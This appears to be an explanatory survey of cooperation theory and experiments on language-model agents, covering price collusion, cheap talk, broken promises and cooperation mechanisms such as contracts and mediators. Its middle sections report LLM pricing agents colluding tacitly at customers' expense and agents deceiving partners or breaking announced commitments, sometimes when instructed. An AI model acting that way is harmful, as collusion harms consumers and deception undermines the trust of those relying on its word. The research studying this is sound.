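In a game of 100 rounds, two ordinary players can therefore cooperate for at least the first 72, even though neither is the unusual type that the other suspects. But this explanation depends on which type they suspect. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, for two players, a suitable choice of the unusual type can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows, even when that type is very unlikely.

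### What people do

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and more than 157,000 choices. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the pair continued. When a game ended, subjects started a new one with another partner, so they could learn from experience.

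The table shows the researchers' estimates of first-round cooperation rates. The estimates are for a game in which the temptation to defect, relative to the gain from mutual cooperation, is half as large as in the game used here.

| | *δ* = 0.105 | *δ* = 0.5 | *δ* = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Players barely responded to the chance of future dealings at first, but responded strongly once they had experience. Even then, many defected in treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium. First-round cooperation in those treatments averaged 49% by the seventh game, compared with 14% in the others.

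Much of the remaining variation comes from the risk of being the only one to cooperate. Suppose a player thinks the partner will use grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defect. With the payoffs used here, grim trigger is the better reply if *p* is at least (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. This threshold is 1 at *δ* = 1/2, 1/2 at *δ* = 2/3, and 1/9 at *δ* = 0.9. Repetition makes the prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt, in which cooperation is a risky equilibrium.

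Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation in the seventh game averaged 56% where a 50% chance of the other player cooperating was enough to justify it, and 16% where it was not. Rates were high only where a much lower chance was enough. For example, in two treatments with *δ* = 0.875, first-round cooperation was 86% when the loss from cooperating alone was a third of the gain from mutual cooperation, but only about a third when the loss was three and a half times the gain.

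Kindness seems to explain little of this cooperation. People who gave more in a separate test of generosity cooperated more only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. When researchers asked subjects why they cooperated, most said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run. These results are therefore more relevant to agents without a conscience than the experiments on promises are, although such agents would still have to learn what experienced subjects learned.

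### When players cannot see clearly

Permanent punishment lowers both players' payoffs if they sometimes mistake cooperation for defection. Suppose both players hear an alarm after every defection, but also, by mistake, after one in ten rounds of mutual cooperation. With *δ* = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average, and each player expects a total of 20 from unbroken cooperation and 10 from constant defection. If they use grim trigger and treat every alarm as a defection, each expects about 15.3.

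They can do better by forgiving. If both defect for two rounds after an alarm and then cooperate again, each expects about 18.5, and neither gains by defecting earlier. A one-round punishment would waste less but would no longer deter defection. People also seem to become more forgiving when errors can occur. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, a computer reversed some of the players' choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that strategies that overlook a first offence or return to cooperation after punishing accounted for about 47% of play without such errors and 74% with them.

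Cooperation is harder to sustain when each player sees something different, because neither knows what the other has seen, as in Rubinstein's email game. The economist George Stigler described the classic case in 1964. Firms that have agreed on a high price can secretly offer discounts, and a rival notices only that its own sales have fallen, which weak demand can also cause. A firm that is sure its rivals are keeping to the agreement will blame poor sales on weak demand and see no reason to start a price war. But if no firm would respond to poor sales, secret discounts go unpunished.

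Talk can help by giving the players a shared record. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, and, separately, Olivier Compte (1998) found conditions under which patient players can sustain cooperation by publicly reporting what they have privately observed. The reports are cheap talk, so players need a reason to be honest. With three players, the group can judge each one using only the reports of the other two. A player's own report then doesn't affect how the others treat that player, so no one gains by lying.

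People sometimes cooperate without such reports. In an experiment by Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette, experienced players cooperated in the first round 65% of the time when they saw each other's actions perfectly and 61% when each received a private signal that was wrong one time in ten.

### Punishments that both sides would rather cancel

Grim trigger has another weakness if the players can talk after a defection. Both now expect a payoff of 1 a round, and both would prefer to forget the defection and return to 2. But if they expect to agree to this every time, defection goes unpunished and the threat no longer deters anyone. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied this problem in 1989. In their weaker definition, an equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that both players like less than another situation the same equilibrium could lead to.

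Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can pass this test if the punishment benefits the victim. After a defection, the offender has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim gets 3 in that round instead of 2, so has no reason to agree to skip it. The offender gets 0. Refusing would give the offender 1 but restart the punishment, so accepting it is worthwhile if 2*δ* is at least 1. The same condition deters the original defection, so the players need no more patience than with grim trigger.

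The evidence that people choose strategies for this reason is mixed. Matthew Embrey, Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti tested a game in which only a medium level of effort could survive renegotiation. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that subjects rarely chose it. But those who cooperated did use more forgiving strategies in versions where the theory favoured short punishments.

### When partners change

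A player who meets a new partner every round can cheat one without facing that partner again. If each new partner sees the player's record and defects against known cheats, the calculation for grim trigger still applies, with *δ* as the chance of another game with anyone. But the record has to show why a player defected. If it lists only actions, someone who punishes a cheat looks like a cheat to the next partner, and so may refuse to punish.

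In 1992, Michihiro Kandori showed that cooperation is possible even among strangers who have no records of each other's past behaviour. Anyone who suffers a defection starts defecting against everyone, so a single defection spreads through the group and eventually reaches the offender. This works best in small groups, and one mistake can destroy cooperation for everybody. In *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), Wolitzky stresses that cooperation in large populations depends on what information people have and which punishments are feasible. In a 2009 experiment, John Duffy and Jack Ochs found that cooperation grew with experience in fixed pairs but did not take hold among people matched at random. Tewolde and colleagues have since tested both repetition and reputation on language models.

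### Collusion on prices

If sellers expect to compete for long enough, the strategies that sustain cooperation can also keep them from undercutting each other, at their customers' expense. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers do so without communicating.

*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) identifies conditions under which cooperation is impossible without talk but nearly complete with it. In the following example, two sellers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with *δ* = 0.9. They don't see each other's actions or their own payoffs, but each privately sees a red or a green light after every round. Whatever the sellers do, each is equally likely to see red or green. The two colours match 90% of the time if both sellers cooperate, but only half the time if either defects.

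Without talk, neither light reveals anything about the other seller, so both defect. With talk, they can announce their colours at the same moment after each round and defect for good after the first mismatch:

- A seller who has cooperated and sees green knows that the other light is probably green too, so the truth gives the best chance of a match.
- A seller who has defected has only an even chance of a match, whatever they announce.
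- Cooperating is worth about 15.3 in total, and defecting once about 14.4.

Neither seller can verify the other's announcement, but comparing the two still exposes cheating. In Awaya and Krishna's earlier work on price-fixing, sales figures serve the same purpose as the lights, because two firms' sales move together less closely when one secretly cuts its price. *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion* (Spector, 2019) adds that firms can use unverifiable sales reports to correct unexpected changes in market share, which reduces their need for price wars. Such reports can help even if the true figures become public later.

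### Language models that set prices

Software can track rivals' prices constantly and respond at once, which makes collusion easier to sustain. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins in German petrol markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would collude without being told to. Two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each saw all prices from the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next decision. The agents could not communicate and were instructed only to maximise their firm's long-run profit.

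The original experiments used GPT-4 with two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. The first repeated the emphasis on profit, and the firms together earned close to what a monopolist who owned both would earn. The second mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the first. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

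The agents seem to keep prices high partly to avoid price wars. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Prices also moved as they would if the agents were punishing cuts and rewarding increases, but only weakly. With the more collusive instructions, a 10-cent cut by one firm was followed by a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits did not change prices, although in theory impatience makes collusion harder. The agents may therefore keep prices high partly because of a general tendency to avoid cutting them, which a more aggressive rival could exploit. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one that charged less earned more.

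*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the test to four firms and to mixtures of models from different companies. In this market, a firm that undercuts three colluding rivals can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round, while competition would give it 0.08. If the price cut ended collusion permanently, undercutting would be profitable only if *δ* were below about 0.54. Lee used the cheapest model from each company, with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The table shows how much of the extra profit from monopoly the firms gained when all four used the same model.

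| Model | Share of the extra profit |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | None |

GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above the monopoly level, where the firms lost too many customers to profit. It did not compete harder than the others, so its result is no evidence of restraint.

Mixing models did not generally prevent collusion. Only markets with one firm per model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini tended to raise prices in mixed markets, but it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek because they charged slightly less and took its customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, again much weaker than the punishments in the theory.

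Instructions not to collude may have little effect. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of firms that chose quantities instead of prices and were run by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Lee, an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, while a prohibition in the models' instructions did not. Models can also collude openly when they are able to communicate. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, run by the company Andon Labs, in which agents did so.

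### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and agents that only watch each other's prices may never make one. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that cases about shared pricing software depend on whether the competitors agreed among themselves, and not just with the supplier. US courts have reached different results. A court in Seattle allowed a claim against the software company Yardi to proceed in 2024, while courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among competitors.

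In November 2025, the department settled a civil case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may now use only rental data that is at least twelve months old and may not report prices for areas smaller than a state. It must also accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement leaves pricing algorithms legal but removes the recent, confidential data that competitors could use to coordinate.

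Glad applied the same reasoning to language models. If two competitors give confidential data to the same model, and each understands that its data will influence the prices the other receives, the model may be the centre of an illegal agreement. A company that deploys an agent to coordinate with competitors remains responsible and cannot defend itself by blaming the model. It is still uncertain how far criminal law extends. *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman, notes that no court has tested its application to pricing algorithms and that a 2015 case ended in a plea deal.

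These rules are best suited to collusion that depends on exchanging information, as in Awaya and Krishna's model. They are harder to apply to the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments, which reached high prices using only their own results and prices that any competitor could see.

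## Does talk make language-model agents cooperate?

Fish and colleagues' pricing agents could not send each other messages, but language-model agents can easily do so. For purely self-interested agents, theory predicts that talk will help them cooperate in a stag hunt, at least when no one gains by lying, and will change nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. People keep more promises than this theory predicts. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could behave as the theory predicts or as people do.

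### Coordination on the stag

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested talk in a four-player stag hunt. Each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag, but a player that hunts stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts hare. A player that hunts hare always gets 3. The players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, none of them hunted stag. When each could broadcast a single word before every round, they hunted stag 96.7% of the time, and the word was usually "stag". In groups of two pairs of related models, messages raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%.

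Talk should work in this kind of game. An agent that plans to hunt hare gains nothing by misleading the others, so Aumann's objection does not apply. The risk is also moderate, since hunting stag is worthwhile once an agent thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other three will all hunt stag.

The size of the effect is less certain. The prompt for agents that could send messages also told them to send a word that would help them coordinate, a hint the silent agents did not get. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), the same four models played 20 games of five rounds with one-word messages, and all four hunted stag in only 77% of rounds.

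Talk was less useful when agents preferred to coordinate on different outcomes. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the battle of the sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with ten runs per setting. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o agents came to coordinate better without messages than with them. Llama 4 Maverick agents did at least as well with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but often did slightly worse with messages in English and Arabic. Farrell's analysis predicts only a small gain, but not a loss, when both players announce their plans at once.

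### Contributions to a common pool

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a group version of the prisoner's dilemma. Five agents running on the same model each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token returns only 0.32 to the agent that contributed it. Contributing nothing is the dominant strategy in a single round, yet each agent ends up with 32 tokens if all contribute everything and 20 if no one contributes.

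The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, with five 20-round games per setting. On average, agents contributed something in 59% of decisions without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% with private messages only. Grok 3 changed most, from 4.5% without messages to 95% with them. Qwen Plus reached only 62% even when it could send both kinds of message. With public messages alone, it broke about a third of its promises.

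Private messages seemed to hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, which contributed in 31.5% of decisions with them and 55.5% in silence. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms, while private ones lead to side deals that no one can enforce. But in another set of silent games with the same rules, Gemini contributed in 96% of decisions. Five games per setting are too few to explain differences between models when the contribution rate without messages varies this much. The measure also counts a contribution of just one token as cooperation. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average contribution rose from 10 tokens to 20 with public messages, so the gain is not just a result of counting small contributions as cooperation.

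These gains may be consistent with the theory, because the game lasts many rounds. An agent that stops contributing while the others give everything gains 13.6 tokens in that round, but loses 12 in every later round if the others stop too. Full contribution can therefore be an equilibrium if agents think another round is at least 53% likely. Talk may then help them choose the better equilibrium, as it does in a stag hunt.

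A dilemma with only one round is a stricter test, and the evidence there is mixed. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), pairs of agents told to be selfish cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when they could exchange words, but not when they could exchange only numbers. Talk had a weaker effect in that game than in the stag hunt. Buscemi and colleagues used both single and repeated dilemmas. Messages made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages they tested. Messages made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic and in most English settings, but less cooperative in Vietnamese.

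Higher contributions can also leave agents worse off. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's games, four agents could pay to punish one another after each of ten rounds. Talk raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 tokens to 128. Each agent would have received 200 if no one had contributed or punished. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

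Talk also raised cooperation from 0% to 100% with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. In that test, however, the game multiplied the pool by four and divided it among four players, so each agent got back every token it contributed and gained nothing by withholding any.

### Promises that models break

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with three to five players. Each model received a prompt that listed every player's public announcement, including its own, and asked for its real choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases. The rate was 63.9% for GPT-5, 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at its expense. Their written reasoning seldom mentioned that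 they were breaking a promise.

The researchers had written the announcements, so the models were not going back on their own words. In Vanberg's experiment, people also kept promises less often when someone else had made them. The prompt also told the models to maximise their own outcome.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote their own promises. Each game had five agents and ten rounds, and there were 20 games per setting. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The models broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game.

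Part of this variation fits the theory. In the "weakest link" game, each agent chooses how hard to work, and the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. An agent that plans to do little gains nothing by persuading the others to do more. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as announced in all 1,000 decisions in this game, while GPT-5.2 deviated from 15.3% of its announcements.

Language-model agents can break most of their promises and still cooperate almost fully. In the "diner's dilemma", five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each agent's best choice is the expensive dish, whatever the others order, but everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, usually by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and earned 2 each. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke 98.4%, but they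 announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99 each.

In the settings where agents broke the most promises, more than 90% of the breaches were already in their private plans. But some models changed their behaviour with experience. In the diner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke more than 90% in every round. When the researchers mixed models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. The resulting differences in payoff lasted from the first round through the tenth.

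### Repair after accidental defections

Talk can also help agents explain what has already happened. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer reversed each agent's chosen action 10% of the time, so neither agent could be sure whether its partner had defected deliberately. After choosing an action, each agent could write one sentence, which its partner read before the next round.

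All the agents ran on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The games lasted 30 rounds, but the researchers told the agents only that there was a 70% chance of another round. With these payoffs and no errors, grim trigger would sustain cooperation whenever that chance was above 50%. Each agent had a hidden persona. Neutral agents tried to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents were instructed not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive agents were instructed to mislead others for their own benefit. The researchers ran 15 games for each pairing of personas, both with and without messages.

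Benevolent agents never broke a promise to cooperate, while neutral agents did so 1.1% of the time and deceptive agents 84% of the time. A neutral agent's message carried about 0.49 bits of information about its next action, compared with 0.02 bits for a deceptive agent's message. One bit would be enough to tell which of two equally likely actions an agent would take.

Honest messages helped agents return to cooperation after both had defected. Neutral agents did so 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. In one silent game, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, and by round 20 they had settled into permanent defection. In a game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could cooperate again, and both cooperated in round 18. Overall cooperation could still be low. Benevolent agents chose to cooperate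 in only 33% of rounds with messages and 28% without.

Agents did not gain by lying in this game, because their partners could respond by defecting. When agents could send messages, deceptive agents earned 1.69 a round against neutral ones, while neutral agents earned 2.33 with each other. The researchers also simulated a population in which personas with higher payoffs became more common. Deceptive agents died out when talk was possible, but without it an all-deceptive population was stable in 26% of the simulations.

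Tirapongprasert and colleagues then looked for signs of deception in Gemma's activations, the numbers the model computes as it produces text. For rounds in which a deceptive agent had promised to cooperate, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to tell deliberate defections from accidental ones. It ranked the cases perfectly, while a classifier trained on the agent's private written reasoning did no better than chance.

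This result is weaker than it looks because only 25 of the 1,261 rounds involved an accidental defection. The activations also came from the point where the model stated its action, so the classifier may have detected the choice to defect rather than a separate intention to deceive.

### What a liar gains from talk

A liar can do much better when the others cannot punish it without hurting themselves. In a second game from Tirapongprasert and colleagues, four agents share an orchard, and each round every agent either harvests apples or cleans up pollution. Harvesters divide the apples, while cleaners get nothing. An average of two agents must clean each round, or pollution builds up and eventually destroys the harvest.

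The table shows average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joins three others.

| Group | Agent | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent agents | Deceiver | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| | Each of the others | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral agents | Deceiver | 3.92 | 7.87 |
| | Each of the others | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The deceiver promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when they could talk, and they could not keep the deceiver away from the apples. Talk raised the group's total payoff in both cases, but the deceiver's gain was larger than the group's, so the other agents earned less than they did without talk.

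El Mir and colleagues put a different kind of liar in the stag hunt, a scripted agent that always said "stag" and always hunted hare. Catching a stag takes all four agents, so the others could not succeed. They hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. The liar harmed them but gained nothing by lying, because hunting hare pays 3 whatever the others do. A second scripted agent, which hunted hare only half the time, averaged a payoff of 2.64. A self-interested agent would have no reason to behave like either, but a saboteur or a faulty program might.

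After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek switched permanently to hare in every game, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that kept trying to cooperate earned 0.45 a round, compared with 2.42 for those that switched to hare. After four failed rounds, one Qwen agent still took the group's cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust.

### Deals between rivals

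*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests talk in a longer game based on the board game *Risk*. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. On each turn, a player can open a private conversation with one rival and can send troops to support a rival's territory. Nothing enforces their deals. The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and the researchers ran more than 1,100 games.

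From 162 starting positions, agents won 22.2% of games when they could negotiate and 12.3% when they were the only player who could not. This shows that being left out of other players' deals makes an agent less likely to win, but not that talk benefits everyone, since each game has only one winner.

In 82 games that each included one human, people kept 65.4% of their agreements. In matching games without humans, agents drawn from the six models kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%. Judging by their private reasoning, the mixed group of agents sent a deceptive message in 20.2% of negotiations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31.2%. In Seyedin and colleagues' games, agents that could elect a manager kept only 18% of the traceable deals to exchange votes for rewards.

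When O'Neill and colleagues told an agent in the conquest game to deceive if necessary, the share of its negotiations that included a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83%, and its win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Telling the agent to bargain harder, without mentioning deception, raised its win rate almost as much, to 30.9%.

### Why talk changes what the models do

Talk may help small models partly by making their play less erratic. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 ten-round games with four open models of seven to nine billion parameters (Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5). The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, a game like chicken, and Harmony, in which cooperating is the dominant strategy. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time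 with one-sentence messages.

With messages, cooperation rose by 18 to 23 percentage points in all four games. The gain was similar in Harmony, where agents have no temptation to defect, so overcoming temptation cannot fully explain it. Without messages, most Qwen agents alternated between the two actions every round. Lorè and colleagues also replaced the messages with unrelated text. In Qwen, this text produced more than half of the immediate steadying effect of a real message, and in Falcon it worked at least as well as a real message. But when they presented the unrelated text as a message from the partner, all four models became less steady, so the models were responding to more than the presence of extra words.

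Prompt wording can matter as much as the messages. El Mir and colleagues hid some messages in the stag hunt, so that each agent saw only those of two neighbours. All four agents hunted stag in 5% of rounds when the prompt mentioned this restriction, and in every round when it didn't. The researchers think that knowing about hidden messages made agents suspicious, but the prompt that mentioned the restriction also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" Even with every message visible, replacing "four players" with "a group of players" coincided with a rise from 77% to 100% in the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag.

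Imitation of human text could explain why words helped selfish agents in *When Numbers Start Talking* but numbers did not. In human writing, a friendly promise often comes before cooperation, and a model may continue that pattern without calculating whether cooperation benefits it. Imitation does not easily explain the many promises that GPT-5.2 planned to break, although people also write about betrayal.

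Training models to be helpful assistants may have a similar effect. In the conquest game, agents promised to support a rival about 0.38 times per deal, compared with 0.06 for humans. O'Neill and colleagues note the tension between being helpful and competing. Qwen and Llama's persistence in the stag hunt might have the same cause. None of these experiments compares a model before and after such training, so they cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the original text or the model's size.

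The evidence on newer models is narrower. The jump from 0% to 96.7% in the stag hunt comes from models released in 2024, and the findings on repair and steadier play come from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Tests of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the newest models in these experiments, measured broken promises and success in negotiation. They did not compare cooperation with and without talk in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Developers have since released stronger models.

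## Which mechanisms lead self-interested language-model agents to cooperate?

Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each give a selfish agent a reason to cooperate that talk alone does not. CoopEval (Tewolde et al., April 2026) was the first study to compare all four on the same models and games.

### Four dilemmas and six models

One of CoopEval's games is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far. The other three are harder:

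- **Public goods.** Three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it put in. Each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2, and the other gets the lower price minus $2. Undercutting a matching price by $1 always pays, which drives both sellers from $5 down to $2.
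- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to entrust a further $4 to a partner who quadruples the money, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets $10 if the investor pays in and the partner shares, and $4 if neither does. The partner earns more by keeping everything, so the investor should hold back.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points, and did not name the games or give the actions revealing labels. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

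Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the results of the last three rounds. A 50% chance is enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma, so 80% was ample. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round. In one version, they saw their new partner's actions in its recent games. A fuller version also showed them the histories of that partner's earlier partners and of those agents' own partners.

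### How agents choose a mediator or a contract

Someone has to design a mediator or a contract, and CoopEval leaves this to the agents:

1. Each agent proposes one design.
2. The agents see all the proposals and approve as many as they like. The design with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.
3. If the design is a mediator, each agent decides whether to delegate to it or act for itself. If it is a contract, it takes effect only if every agent signs, and the agents then choose their actions.

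A proposed mediator specifies which action it will take for each possible number of players who delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule "defect if one player delegates and cooperate if both do" recreates Monderer and Tennenholtz's mediator.

A proposed contract attaches a payment to each action, as the earlier penalty contract did for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Of the proposed contracts, 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others did. In the trust game, the success rate was 50% to 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%. A group needs only one good proposal, and in most settings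 at least one won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

### How much each mechanism helped

The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after a simulation in which more successful models become more common.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
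|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

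Contracts had the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. They were barely ahead of mediators in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did best in the trust game.

The agents seem to have cooperated for selfish reasons. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the agents' written reasoning for each decision, and the most common justifications were the agent's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium.

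### Why mechanisms that are equal in theory gave different results

Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, fuller reputation records, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in an equilibrium without empty threats. For mechanisms that rely on future rounds, those rounds must be likely enough. The result for shorter reputation records is weaker because it allows threats that aren't credible. But defecting throughout is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, so how well a mechanism works in practice depends on how easily agents find the cooperative equilibrium and how much they must assume about one another.

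A well-designed contract requires the least of agents, because once everyone has signed, each can cooperate without predicting what the others will do. A mediator requires more, since in the traveller's dilemma and the trust game no mediator design can make delegating the best choice regardless of what the other player does. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediators and contracts. GPT-4o sometimes identified a dominant action but still randomised to "stay unpredictable".

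In repeated games, an agent also has to guess what its partner will do first and how it will respond. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which invited retaliation.

Reputation worked worst because the models hardly rewarded good behaviour. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. An agent facing such partners gains little from a good reputation.

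Payoffs were lower with the fuller record in all four games, although the trust game accounts for almost two thirds of the difference. In theory the fuller record should help, because it shows why a partner defected. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models cope badly with long histories, or with the way the prompt laid them out. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the fuller record from three rounds to two raised the score from 0.36 to 0.54. Extending it to four rounds also raised the score slightly, to 0.41, so length alone does not explain the results. Lowering the chance of another round from 80% to 70% raised the score to 0.47, the opposite of what theory predicts. With only three repeats per combination, some of these differences may be due to chance.

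When the researchers ran a stag hunt as a check, the ranking of mechanisms changed completely. Agents that hunted stag together received 5 each. Average payoffs were 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.96 with the shorter reputation records, 4.79 with repetition, 4.71 with a mediator and 4.33 with a contract. GPT-4o and Qwen did poorly with contracts, possibly because contracts complicated a game that needs no penalties.

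### What happens when successful models spread

People may stop using agents that earn less than others. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection. The six models start with equal shares of a population, and the simulation runs for 1,000 steps. Each step multiplies a model's share by *e*^(0.1*u*), where *u* is its average payoff against the current population, then rescales the shares to sum to 1. If one model earns one point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step.

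Without a mechanism, selection removes the cooperators. GPT-4o earned less than the models that exploited it. As it disappeared, those models lost the points they had been taking from it, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

Mediators, contracts and repetition reverse the direction of selection. With a mediator, GPT-4o's average payoff was only 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged between 0.85 and 0.87. As GPT-4o's share shrank, the other models met more partners who also delegated to the mediator, and the average payoff rose to 1. Under repetition, it rose to 0.99 without outside enforcement.

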